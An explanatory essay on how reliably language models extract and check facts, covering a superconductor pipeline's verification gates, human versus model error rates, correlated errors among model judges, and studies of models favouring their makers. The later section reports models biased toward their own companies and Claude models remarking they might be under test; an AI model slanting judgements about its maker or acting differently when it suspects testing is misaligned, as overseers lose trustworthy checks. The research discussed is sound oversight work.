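Nearly all of these tests used models that are now old. *Calling the AI bluff*, from the AI services marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, reports a small test of current ones. It asked 16 models for facts that were missing from web pages, each of which contained something similar that a model might give instead. For example, a page without a current price might show "Was $493.00", and one without an author might list a fact-checker.

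When the prompt gave no warning, the models filled in the missing field 71% of the time. When it told them to leave absent fields empty and not to guess, the rate fell to 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from filling in the field on 14 of 36 pages to 1, and GPT-6 Luna went from 25 to 5. Every model improved, although Solar Pro 4 still filled in the field on 19 of 36 pages.

Each model was run once on about 36 trick pages, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary documents. But the effect of one sentence in the prompt is too large to be luck, so a hallucination rate depends on both the model and its instructions. The marketplace counts all of these answers as made up, but many were probably the decoys, which are real values in the wrong field. A check that only looked for the number on the page would have passed them.

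Companies often leave out facts that an AI oversight index asks for, such as the size of the training data, but publish something close to them. A language model can mistake what they published for the missing fact.

### Five gates for a superconductor database

Lu's pipeline puts every extracted value through five checks, which Lu calls gates:

1. Verbatim evidence: the model has to supply a quotation for each value, and software has to find that quotation in the paper. The software ignores differences in fonts and dashes. It doesn't accept a quotation of under 24 characters on a simple match, because something as short as "Tc 200 K" could match by accident.
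2. Material binding: the sentence with the value, or the text around it, has to name the material.
3. Physical plausibility: software rejects temperatures outside the known range for that family of materials. The limit is 200 K for everything except hydrides, which are compounds of hydrogen.
4. How the value was obtained: software looks for words that suggest a prediction or an observation, and drops the value if the sentence reads as a calculation. If the wording doesn't settle it, the value stays, with a flag that records the extraction model's own judgement.
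5. Cross-paper agreement: when several papers report the same material, software groups values that lie within 1 K of each other. If no group dominates, it keeps the better-documented record.

The quotation check is meant to catch invented claims, material binding is meant to catch claims attached to the wrong subject, and the fourth gate is meant to catch forecasts. The only defences against errors in the paper itself are checking whether its claims are plausible and whether other papers agree.

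The gates rejected 659,252 values. Of these, 644,438 had no verbatim evidence, 13,121 were temperatures that the text didn't link to the material, and 1,693 were temperatures that appeared to be calculated.

Lu points out that most papers don't mention most of the properties that the pipeline asks for, so the 644,438 values that the gate removed may not all be hallucinations. For each of seven rarely reported properties, the gate removed between about 76,000 and 79,000 values. These counts are so similar that the gate seems to have counted nearly every attempt to fill those fields, possibly including attempts where the model had found nothing.

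The published figures also lack a usable denominator for calculating an error rate. The pipeline proposed 19,576 records with up to ten of these properties each, or at most 195,760 values. That is less than a third of the number rejected, so the rejections must include candidates that never became records.

The 13,121 misattached temperatures are more informative because, if the gates ran in the order listed, each one came with a real quotation and was still wrong for the material it was attached to.

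Another filter removed 8,076 of the 19,576 proposed records (41%) because they named something that isn't a superconductor. Lu calls this the characteristic hallucination of a model reading a reference list. But if the names did come from the reference lists, the model put real compounds in a database where they didn't belong, rather than inventing them.

### What survived

After merging duplicates, Lu had 3,137 records and drew a sample of 500 that matched the database's proportions of material families and temperature ranges. Two models that were not used in the extraction then read the full text of each paper and checked whether the value was in the text, whether the text was about that material, and whether the value was measured or calculated.

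The first judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, answered yes to the first two questions for 467 records (93.4%, with a 95% interval of 90.9% to 95.3%). The second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so for 91.8%. If the first judge's answers are correct, about 200 of the 3,137 records are unsupported.

Lu read the 33 rejected records by hand, and most of the examples in the paper are misreadings of numbers that did appear in the source. One source said that a compound's transition temperature was above 40 K, but the database recorded it as exactly 40 K. Another record gave iron selenide a transition temperature of 6.5 K, based on a sentence saying that films of it were *not* superconducting down to 6.5 K. A third record gave the amount by which a temperature had risen instead of the temperature itself.

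The 93.4% may also include calculated values that the database recorded as measurements. Lu counts a calculated value as correct if the paper states it for the right material, which is fair as long as the database marks it as calculated. The first judge found 38 calculated values in the sample, but the database had marked only 23 of them as calculated and recorded the other 15 as measurements. Counting those 15 as errors could lower the share of good records to 90.4%, or a little above that if some of them were among the 33 already rejected.

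These errors matter most at the top of the rankings. Four of the five records above 290 K are calculations. The highest temperature listed for a copper oxide, 175 K, comes from a scaling formula. The highest for an iron-based material, 109 K, belongs to a layer of iron selenide one unit thick, but the database assigns it to the bulk material, which superconducts at about 8 K. Lu gives this mistake as an example of what the second gate stops, but the value passed because the sentence did name iron selenide.

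The audit's reliability depends on its two judges. According to the breakdown, they agreed on 96% of records (480 of 500), but they accepted so many that chance alone would produce about 86% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is roughly 0.71. Both judges are DeepSeek models, so they may well miss the same errors. Lu describes hand checks of the rejected records and the calculated ones, but not of the other accepted records. Having a physicist read even 50 of those would tell us more than adding a third model.

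### What a quotation can and can't prove

A rule requiring verbatim quotes is easy to apply, and ordinary software can enforce it without a model's judgement. It stops most outright inventions, because a model can't easily find a genuine quotation for a number that isn't in the paper. It also saves the next checker from searching the whole document.

But an accurate quotation can be used out of context, as the announcements about Anthropic's cloud partners could be. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a system that screens studies and extracts data from them. For 70–71% of fields, the system's answer fully matched the reference and software found at least one supporting excerpt in the study, compared with 53–56% for a single prompt. *ReviewPilot* warns that someone still has to check whether the excerpts support the values.

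The quotation a tool gives in support of a value may not show where the value came from. *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports that when extractions were repeated from different Elicit accounts, 90% of the values matched but only 46% of the supporting quotes did. In the tool's high-accuracy mode, 77% of values and 10% of quotes matched. Some of the differences between quotes are harmless, since a paper may state its sample size in several places. But they could also mean that the tool sometimes generates a value first and then finds a passage to support it.

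The rule does not prevent omissions, since a model that left every field blank would never break it. A strict version can also cause omissions by rejecting a correct value when a PDF conversion has garbled the sentence, or when the fact appears only in a chart. Lu accepts some of these omissions, reasoning that rejecting a real measurement loses one record, while accepting a misattributed one silently corrupts the database. That is sensible for a physics database, but less so for a transparency index, where a company can lose a point because of a gap.

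### The same errors in an AI record

Suppose that a database has a field for training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model. The source is an (invented) news article with these three sentences:

- "An outside research group estimates that Model B took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train."
- "The company has never published a figure."
- "The group put Model B's predecessor, Model A, at 8 × 10²⁴."

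Suppose also that the journalist made a slip, and that the group's report actually gives 3 × 10²⁵ for Model B. Here is how each error might look in the database:

| Entry for Model B | What is wrong | Would a quotation check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | No such number is in the article | Yes |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | This is Model A's figure | No |
| 5 × 10²⁵, disclosed by the company | An outside group estimated it | No |
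| 5 × 10²⁵, estimated by an outside group | The article misstates the estimate | No |

Checking that the sentence mentions Model B wouldn't catch the second entry, because the sentence mentions both models. The 109 K figure got through for the same reason.

For a transparency index, the worst of these entries is an estimate recorded as a disclosure, because the company gets credit for publishing something it did not disclose. The estimate may still be good, and a database of training compute might reasonably include it, but the database needs a separate field for who produced the figure, with its own supporting quotation.

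Lu's fourth gate classifies a sentence as an observation if it contains the wording of both observation and prediction, and at least two of the 15 unmarked calculations passed for this reason. Lu proposes giving the wording of prediction priority and requiring the sentence to state how the number was obtained. Under the same rule for training compute, "estimates" would take priority over any wording that suggests a disclosure, and the field would stay "unknown" if the sentence didn't make clear whether the figure was disclosed or estimated.

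None of this would catch the journalist's slip, which a checker can find only by opening the group's own report. Comparing the article with other news coverage might make things worse, because ten outlets that copied the same wrong number would look like ten independent sources.

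## When a model and a person disagree, who is right?

Most of the accuracy figures so far measure agreement with people's answers, so a model's correct answer is marked wrong wherever the person made a mistake. Helms Andersen and colleagues, for example, compared Elicit and ChatGPT with a "gold standard" of data that two people had extracted, and the tools scored between 88.8% and 92.2%. If the people had got 5% of those values wrong, a tool that extracted every value correctly would have scored about 95%, while one that gave the same values as the people, including the mistakes, would have scored 100%.

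### How often people get it wrong

*Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?* (E, Saldanha and colleagues) uses results from a randomised trial in which people extracted data from medical articles. Two investigators wrote the answer key. People who had published at least three systematic reviews made errors on 19% of items, and less experienced people on 21%. When extracting the medical studies' results, people left items out (45%) far more often than they recorded wrong values (5%). The human error rate of about 1% mentioned earlier may be so much lower because it covered only the values that people had recorded.

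Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, reviewed six studies of data extraction by people. In one, typical error rates were 24% to 26%, regardless of the extractors' experience. Another, *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared three reviews of the same eight studies of hip replacements. The researchers treated their own review as correct. By that standard, the other two had inaccurate figures in 8% to 17% of cases and had selected different data in 8% to 42%. If the researchers had treated one of the other reviews as correct, they would have attributed many of the same differences to different reviewers.

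Having a second person helps but doesn't remove the problem. Mathes and colleagues cite a study that found about a fifth more errors when one person extracted the data and another verified them than when two people extracted them independently. An error also got through in their own paper, although an experienced statistician had extracted the data and an experienced epidemiologist had verified them. The text calls the study's 21.7% figure a "risk difference", which would mean 21.7 percentage points, while the table correctly calls it a relative difference.

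The highest error rates come from Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*. They had 100 people extract figures on side effects from medical trials. After cross-checking, the error rate fell from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for trials of other treatments. The participants were postgraduate students, according to an earlier version of the paper by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), so professionals might do better.

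These rates also count trials rather than single numbers. If one wrong number makes a trial wrong, and each trial has four numbers with a 21% chance of error each, about 61% of trials will be wrong:

1 − 0.79⁴ ≈ 0.61

No one has an answer key for what AI companies disclose, but the transparency indexes report how often their scorers disagreed. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers disagreed on 148 of 1,000 scores, with a kappa of 0.67. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they disagreed on 206 of 1,400. If every indicator has one correct score, one of the two scorers was wrong in each of those 206 cases. Their average error rate was then at least 7% (206 of their 2,800 combined scores), and higher if both sometimes made the same mistake.

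### Going back to the sources

Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, tried to find out who was right when a model and people disagreed. They started with a published review of AI in medical education, whose authors had answered 17 questions about each of 187 publications, for a total of 3,179 answers. Long and colleagues then had language models answer the same questions. For each one, the model had to find relevant quotations, explain how they led to an answer, and then give the answer.

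The error analysis used GPT-4o, which disagreed with the people on 769 answers (24.2%). For each disagreement, GPT-5-mini checked GPT-4o's answer and the person's answer separately against the publication. Two of the researchers sorted the errors by type.

| Result | Answers | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Model and people agreed | 2,410 | 75.8% |
| They disagreed, but both answers were justifiable | 330 | 10.4% |
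| One or both lacked detail or were slightly misclassified | 253 | 8.0% |
| Only the model was inaccurate | 47 | 1.5% |
| Only the people were inaccurate | 138 | 4.3% |
| Both were inaccurate | 1 | under 0.1% |

The model was therefore inaccurate on 1.51% of all answers and the people on 4.37%. A conventional test would have shown the model matching the reference standard only 75.8% of the time. Even if the test had ignored differences of interpretation and detail, it would have counted all 186 inaccuracies as the model's errors, almost four times as many as the model made.

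The people sometimes gave the authors' home country as the study's location, or named a language model that the study hadn't used. GPT-4o's inaccuracies were mostly omissions and wrong categories. The check found no case in which GPT-4o attributed a fact to a publication that didn't state it.

Agreement between models and people depended much more on the question than on the model. They nearly always agreed on a paper's title, but often disagreed on why a study had used AI or how far AI had changed a teaching task. To see whether people had the same trouble, two of the researchers answered five of the questions again for 30 publications. Their answers matched the original ones no more closely than the model's did, and they disagreed on the same questions. The experts who rated incident severity for the MIT tracker had also agreed poorly with each other.

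### How well does the finding hold up?

The comparison between people is the weakest part because it covers only 150 answers, which is too few to show that people and models are equally consistent. The researchers also chose the five questions to cover high, moderate and low agreement, which makes it easier to find the same pattern twice.

The breakdown also depends on GPT-5-mini, which comes from the same company as GPT-4o and may accept that model's reasoning too readily. But the main conclusion would hold even if GPT-5-mini made a fair number of mistakes. GPT-5-mini attributed 583 of the 769 disagreements to interpretation, detail or slight misclassification. If a quarter of those were really serious errors, the other 437 would still be most of the disagreements.

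The claim that people made nearly three times as many errors as the model is less certain. Long and colleagues checked only the disagreements, so they would have missed any mistake that the model and the people shared. If 2% of the 2,410 matching answers were wrong, each side would have 48 more errors. The model's error rate would rise to 3.0% and the people's to 5.9%, so the people would have made about twice as many errors as the model.

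The ratio also falls if less serious faults are included. The model gave 135 answers that lacked detail or were slightly misclassified, and the people gave 146. Adding these to the inaccuracies brings the totals to 183 for the model and 285 for the people, or 5.8% and 9.0%. A slight misclassification might mean choosing the second level of a four-level scale when the third fits better, but in an index that scores only 0 or 1, an error of one level gives the opposite score.

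Like the MIT team, the researchers had tuned their prompts on the test material. These researchers tuned theirs to match the people's answers, so agreement on new publications would probably be lower. The tuning may also have reduced the model's errors, while the people's answers stayed as the original review had published them.

Long and colleagues guarded against one source of inflated scores, a model's prior knowledge of the published review. GPT-5 agreed with the published answers unusually well on some questions, and when they asked whether it knew the review, it named the authors and the journal. They therefore excluded it from further analysis. The other models either predated the review or didn't recognise it. The check is sensible, but a model may have learned from a document without being able to name it.

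All the researchers are inventors on a patent application for the extraction system, so they have an interest in a good result. It is still plausible that people make more mistakes than a well-instructed model, because otto-SR also extracted medical data more accurately than people did. The exact ratio may not hold for other data.

### Four kinds of disagreement

To sort a disagreement, someone has to open the source and test each answer against it, preferably without knowing which one came from the model. There are four main possibilities:

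| Kind | What the source shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | It supports only the person's answer | Keep the person's answer and look for the same error elsewhere |
| Human error | It supports only the model's answer | Correct the record and the reference standard, then rescore the model |
| Ambiguous question | It supports both answers, depending on how one reads the question | Rewrite the question and apply it again to every record |
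| Different level of detail | Both answers are correct, but one contains more | Decide how much detail the field needs |

Both answers can be wrong as well, so the person checking shouldn't just pick the better one.

When scorers disagree because a question is ambiguous, they should clarify the scoring rule rather than just pick one score. Suppose two scorers disagree about whether a partial disclosure earns a point, and they settle on 1 for that company. If the rule stays vague, another company with the same disclosure may get a 0, even if the scorers discuss both cases carefully.

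Differences in detail can be very common. Bianchi and colleagues compared Elicit's answers on seven fields in 20 medical trials with summaries that one person had written and another had checked. Elicit gave more correct information than the people in 29.3% of cases and equal information in 20.7%. In another 45.7%, the partial matches mentioned earlier, Elicit left out something important.

Bianchi and colleagues added the "more" category only during peer review. Before that, their scheme had no separate category for correct facts that the people had left out. But more information isn't always better. Elicit gave more information on the study design in all 20 trials, but less on the effects of the treatment in 19. Someone who wants to know whether the treatment worked would rather have the information on effects than the extra details about design.

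Even the number of participants matched fully in only 8 of the 20 trials. A trial may recruit 120 people, assign 110 to treatments and analyse 96, so a field called "participants" can have three correct values. If that caused a mismatch, the field needs a better definition.

### Using repeated runs to find unclear questions

Sorting disagreements takes time, so ideally unclear questions would be fixed before collecting answers. Long and colleagues suggest trying to find these questions by having a model answer each one several times. They ran GPT-4o-mini five times on every question, combined the answers, and repeated the process. The model tended to disagree with people on the same questions where its two sets of combined answers differed, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 17 questions.

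One recommendation is to rewrite a question whose answers vary, adding definitions and examples, and run it again. If the answers become consistent, the original wording was probably the problem. If they still vary, the question may have more than one defensible answer, and people need to decide how to handle it.

The correlation doesn't prove that ambiguity causes the variation. A model that keeps changing its answer can't consistently match a person's fixed answer, even if the question is clear and the model just finds it hard. Long and colleagues therefore also check whether the source supports each answer.

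A model's consistency is even weaker evidence that its answer is right. GPT-4o-mini agreed with itself more than with people. If a model treats a promise to publish a safety test as publishing one, it may give the same wrong score in all ten runs. The correlation also applies to whole questions, so it can't show which individual answers are wrong.

How much the answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls the model's randomness. Answers that look consistent at a low temperature may vary more at a higher one. Long and colleagues note that the method is less useful with reasoning models such as GPT-5, which don't let users adjust the temperature and tend to vary less. Asking the question in several different wordings might work better with those models, but they didn't test this.

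### One indicator, several possible disputes

The 2025 transparency index scores companies on whether they disclose the amount and type of the main hardware used to build their model. For Llama 4, Meta disclosed 7.38 million GPU hours on H100 chips, where a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Suppose a language model gives Meta 1 point for this and a person gives 0.

The model and the person both read the same accurate figure, but they disagree about whether GPU hours are an "amount" of hardware. GPU hours don't show how many chips Meta had, because the same total could mean 10,000 chips running for 31 days or 30,000 running for about 10. The person is right by Wan and colleagues' reading. They concluded that Meta had disclosed the type of hardware but not the amount, and contrasted this with Meta's 2024 disclosure of 16,000 A100 chips.

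Whether the language model made an error depends on its instructions. If they said that the company must give the number of chips, the model was wrong. If they contained only the short question, the question was ambiguous. The team could fix it by adding that GPU hours alone don't count, but would then have to apply the new wording to all 13 companies. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed "about 1,500 processors", with roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, so the rule should also cover approximate numbers.

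The same disclosure could produce the other kinds of disagreement. If the person missed Meta's document, wrote "no hardware disclosed" and gave 0, the score would be right but the record would contain a human error. If one checker wrote "H100" and the other wrote "7.38 million GPU hours on H100s", they would differ only in detail. The longer answer is more useful because it lets the next person see why Meta scored 0.

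## Is it circular to use AI to check data about AI?

People who call this work circular may have any of four problems in mind:

- A company's model may assess that company. The agent that searched for Anthropic's disclosures for the 2025 transparency index ran on Anthropic's own Claude. OpenAI's models decide which news stories the OECD counts as AI incidents, including stories about OpenAI.
- A model may check the work of a similar model. At the OECD, GPT-4o reclassifies the events that GPT-4o mini has let through.
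- A model may have seen the answers before the test. GPT-5, for example, could name the authors of the published review that Long and colleagues were using to test models.
- AI may have written the source. OpenAI's o3-mini writes the OECD's incident summaries, and later reads them to help decide whether a new event duplicates an old one.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Having Google's Gemini check Anthropic's disclosures would avoid any bias Claude has towards Anthropic, but it wouldn't help with a news article that a chatbot wrote.

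### How much a second checker catches

Suppose two checkers each get 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no records wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the second checker will be wrong on 10 of the first one's 100 mistakes, so both will be wrong on 1% of all records. If they tend to slip on the same records, the figure is higher:

share that both get wrong = e² + r × e × (1 − e)

Here e is the error rate and r is the correlation between the two checkers' errors. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The overlap can't be larger than e, so the most that can be added to chance is e − e², or e × (1 − e), and r is the fraction of that maximum that actually occurs. At r = 0 the mistakes are independent, and at r = 1 the checkers fail on exactly the same records. With e = 10% and r = 0.6:

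0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064

Both checkers are now wrong on 64 records instead of 10, so the second one catches only 36 of the first one's 100 mistakes. It would have caught 90 if their errors were independent.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | First checker's mistakes caught | Checkers agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% | 86.5% | 3.8% |
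| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% | 89.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 92.8% | 6.9% |

The values in the last two columns rise together. Checkers that miss the same errors agree more often, which makes them look more reliable, but each agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Errors are hardest to catch in yes-or-no fields, because two checkers that are both wrong must give the same answer. For a date or an amount, they may give different wrong answers, and the mismatch will alert someone.

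### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the rates were 42% and 13%. These rates are not the r in the formula, because they only cover questions that both models got wrong.

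How much it helps to combine several models' answers depends heavily on the subject. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. By contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that wrong answers in competition mathematics scatter so widely that a panel almost never settles on the same one, and that bigger panels do clearly better. On graduate-level science questions, the panel agreed on a wrong answer 3% of the time. Judging a document against a vague indicator is probably more like law than competition mathematics, because there is usually one tempting wrong answer.

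Several studies from 2026 report r directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven companies a task close to verification, which was to read pairs of sentences and decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions with known answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels on product data.

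| Test | Same model family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |

An r of 0.6 is therefore near the top of the range measured for this kind of task, and 0.4 is more typical. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a lower average of 0.25 among 15 open models judging whether simple claims were true.

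Using another company's model helps less than one might expect. At a 10% error rate, the *SynthAVE* correlations imply that both checkers are wrong on 5.8% of records if they come from the same family and 4.1% if they don't. In the other two tests the gain would be smaller. Kohli's three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and the most similar of all, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Running the same model again is worse still. On questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between two runs of one small model and about 0.6 between different models. (Those are correlations between the sizes of numerical errors, so they don't belong in the formula above.)

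Adding more models runs into the same limit. Kohli uses a standard formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes a panel is worth:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

A panel of models with that correlation can never be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes, however many models join it. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. This is a problem for auditing tools such as the one in *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), which was built partly for compliance officers and relies on agreement among several model judges to reduce bias.

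Errors in the answer key may account for some of the measured correlation, since models that are right where the key is wrong all appear to have made the same mistake. Kohli's key was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed a lot on a third of the items. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, so bad keys and ambiguous questions can't explain most of the correlation.

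Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement between models predicts correctness in every setting tested, though weakly (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). High agreement therefore doesn't establish that the models are right. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 maths tutoring conversations. Their kappa with each other was 0.76 to 0.78, which most researchers would call substantial, but their kappa with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60.

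### Do better models make the problem worse?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same in their data. Whether this undermines oversight depends on what one counts.

Better models leave fewer errors in a dataset, but those errors are harder for another model to find. If two checkers each err on 10% of records and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong on 4.5% of records. If better models err on only 5% of records but have a correlation of 0.46, both are wrong on 2.4%. However, the second checker now catches 51% of the first one's mistakes instead of 55%.

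Voting can't correct the records that every model gets wrong. In Chen's test of 15 models, all of them were wrong on 3.3% of the mixed questions. When 67 models were tested on 330 mathematics problems, all were wrong on 5.2% (17 problems), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. With so few problems, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that pairwise correlations can underestimate how often a whole panel fails together.

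Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared mistakes without using human answers. Each checker separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "the company names its compute provider" and "the company does not name its compute provider". If both checkers accept both statements, both have made a mistake, whatever the company did. This method found 30% to 78% of the shared mistakes in the models' written answers. In the rest, a model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer. The method will find fewer mistakes in models that contradict themselves less, so finding none doesn't mean that the checkers were right.

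### Do models favour their makers?

There is good evidence that some models favour their own companies when they discuss bad news. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies 25 kinds of question about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. They registered their method in advance. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was.

Finke and Casper tested whether each company's models were more favourable to that company than one would expect from how they treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. They made both comparisons because Claude could be gentle about Anthropic because it is gentle about everyone, or because Anthropic's scandals are milder. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a model was always as positive as possible about its own company and as negative as possible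 about the rest.

| Company | Favouritism | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Alibaba | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Meta | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Google | −0.01 | −0.03 to 0.00 |

At all four companies whose models showed bias, the newest models showed the least. They may really be less biased, or they may be better at recognising a test. Nobody outside the companies knows what causes the bias. A company could have trained its models to protect its reputation, or the bias could be a side effect of something like training on text by its employees.

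In at least 23 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 said it might be being tested, and all of these answers were about stories that broke after the model's training data ended. One answer suggested that the test was whether it would accept "fabricated documents that cast Anthropic negatively". This matters for incident databases because nearly every new incident happens after the training data of the model classifying it ends. A model that is quicker to doubt such stories when they concern its maker could leave some of them out.

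Other evidence of self-preference comes from tasks less like checking data. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of good and bad words and had them write one of two model names after each word. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o sorted the words in its own favour about 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. The preference vanished when the researchers used the programming interface, where GPT-4o wasn't told which model it was. It returned when they told GPT-4o its name, and switched to the rival when they gave it a false one. A pipeline that doesn't tell the model what it is may therefore avoid some of the bias, although newer models may know anyway.

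Models' preference for their own *answers* appears to be weaker than earlier studies suggested. A judge may pick its own wrong answer over another model's correct one simply because it can't solve the problem. To test for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies and replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge picked that one just as often, self-preference couldn't be the reason. On average, this correction removed about 90% of the measured effect, and around half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. In one reading test, Llama 4 Scout had picked its own wrong answer 35% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

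Apparent favouritism can therefore be another case of correlated errors. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. In a study by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. Tests for self-preference can also be circular. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured it by comparing judges with a "gold" standard that came from three other language models.

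None of these studies tested whether a model makes more mistakes about its maker when it extracts or verifies facts. Finke and Casper came closest, since some of their questions asked whether an article was correct, but their scores combined an answer's tone, content and completeness. They also found no favouritism when models acted as judges, though the judges weren't told which model had written each answer. Claude may plausibly give Anthropic too much credit for its disclosures, but none of these studies has shown that it does. In the transparency index, the agent added to what people had found on 13 of Anthropic's indicators, the same as its average across the six companies.

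The harm would also depend on where in the process the bias acted. For the index, an agent that favoured Anthropic would return too much evidence, and the people reviewing everything it returned could discard the excess. In the first step of the OECD's process, a model that favoured OpenAI would drop stories about the company, and the OECD's method describes no human review of dropped stories. GPT-4o, which does part of this sorting, was one of the OpenAI models in Finke and Casper's study.

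A maintainer could test whether models favor their own developers by having two companies' models score both companies. Suppose Claude gives Anthropic 42 points and Google 44, while Gemini gives Anthropic 37 and Google 45. Claude's scores put Anthropic 2 points behind Google, and Gemini's put it 8 points behind. The 6-point difference means at least one model's scores are wrong, but it doesn't show which. People would have to check the documents behind the disputed points to find out.

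### Has the model already seen the answers?

If a model was trained on a dataset, a test on that dataset partly measures memorization. This is a risk with transparency scores and incident entries, which are public and in some cases have been online for years. A model that scores well on incidents from 2023 may do worse on new ones.

Outsiders usually can't rule out that a model was trained on the data it is checking. Wan and colleagues scored companies on whether they measure and disclose the overlap between their training data and the tests they use to evaluate their models, and no company did so adequately. Outsiders therefore can't look up whether a model was trained on the transparency index.

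Suspiciously good answers are one clue that a model saw the data in training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 events. On some questions at least one model gave a nearly certain prediction, which suggests that the outcome was in the training data. Removing these questions left 414, and the correlation between the models' errors barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78, so leaked answers weren't the reason the models made the same mistakes. Leaks can still produce shared errors, because two models that have memorised the same wrong entry will both confirm it.

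The safest test uses records newer than the training data of every model involved. Such records are easy to get for an incident database, since new entries arrive every week. This approach also tests the model on the work it will do, including handling news it has never seen.

Relying on memory can also cause errors outside tests, if a model recalls a figure that the company has since withdrawn. Requiring the model to quote a current document should prevent most of these errors.

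### When AI wrote the source

Finke and Casper cite estimates that about 9% of online news articles are at least partly AI-generated, and that at least 30% of new web pages in Google's search results contain a substantial amount of AI text. Neither figure is specific to AI incidents, but incident databases rely mainly on news, so some of their sources are presumably at least partly AI-generated.

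AI can make an error come back as apparent confirmation, though AI-written text isn't necessarily wrong and people put plenty of errors into newspapers without it. Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot who built a faulty hiring tool, gets the wrong company and prints it. A model copies the name into an incident database, with an accurate quotation from the article. A later model trains on both the article and the entry, so the wrong name now matches its training data as well as the article, even though every check was done properly.

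The OECD's monitor is slightly circular. If o3-mini leaves the city out of a summary, the same model may later fail to match that summary to a new report of the same accident. A researcher who downloads the monitor's summaries and classifies them with another model is classifying o3-mini's account of the news. Returning to the original articles avoids both problems but requires reading much more text.

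Companies can also tailor their documents to language models. A well-tailored document could mislead every model that processes text in a similar way, so agreement between two such models would give little protection.

### Does a human check solve the problem?

Defenders of AI checking can argue that it isn't circular if people independently check a random sample of the model's records, just as a thermometer factory can measure the temperature of its office with its own thermometers if someone has compared them with a trusted instrument. People can estimate the model's error rate from the sample, regardless of who made the model or what it was trained on. If they check 400 records and find 20 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%, even if the model is Claude and the records are about Anthropic. Kim and colleagues recommend something similar for model judges, with a separate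 calibration for each pair of judge and model.

The people don't have to be more accurate than the model, because what matters most is that they make different mistakes. When two checkers have different error rates, Gorbett and colleagues' version of the formula applies:

share that both get wrong = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

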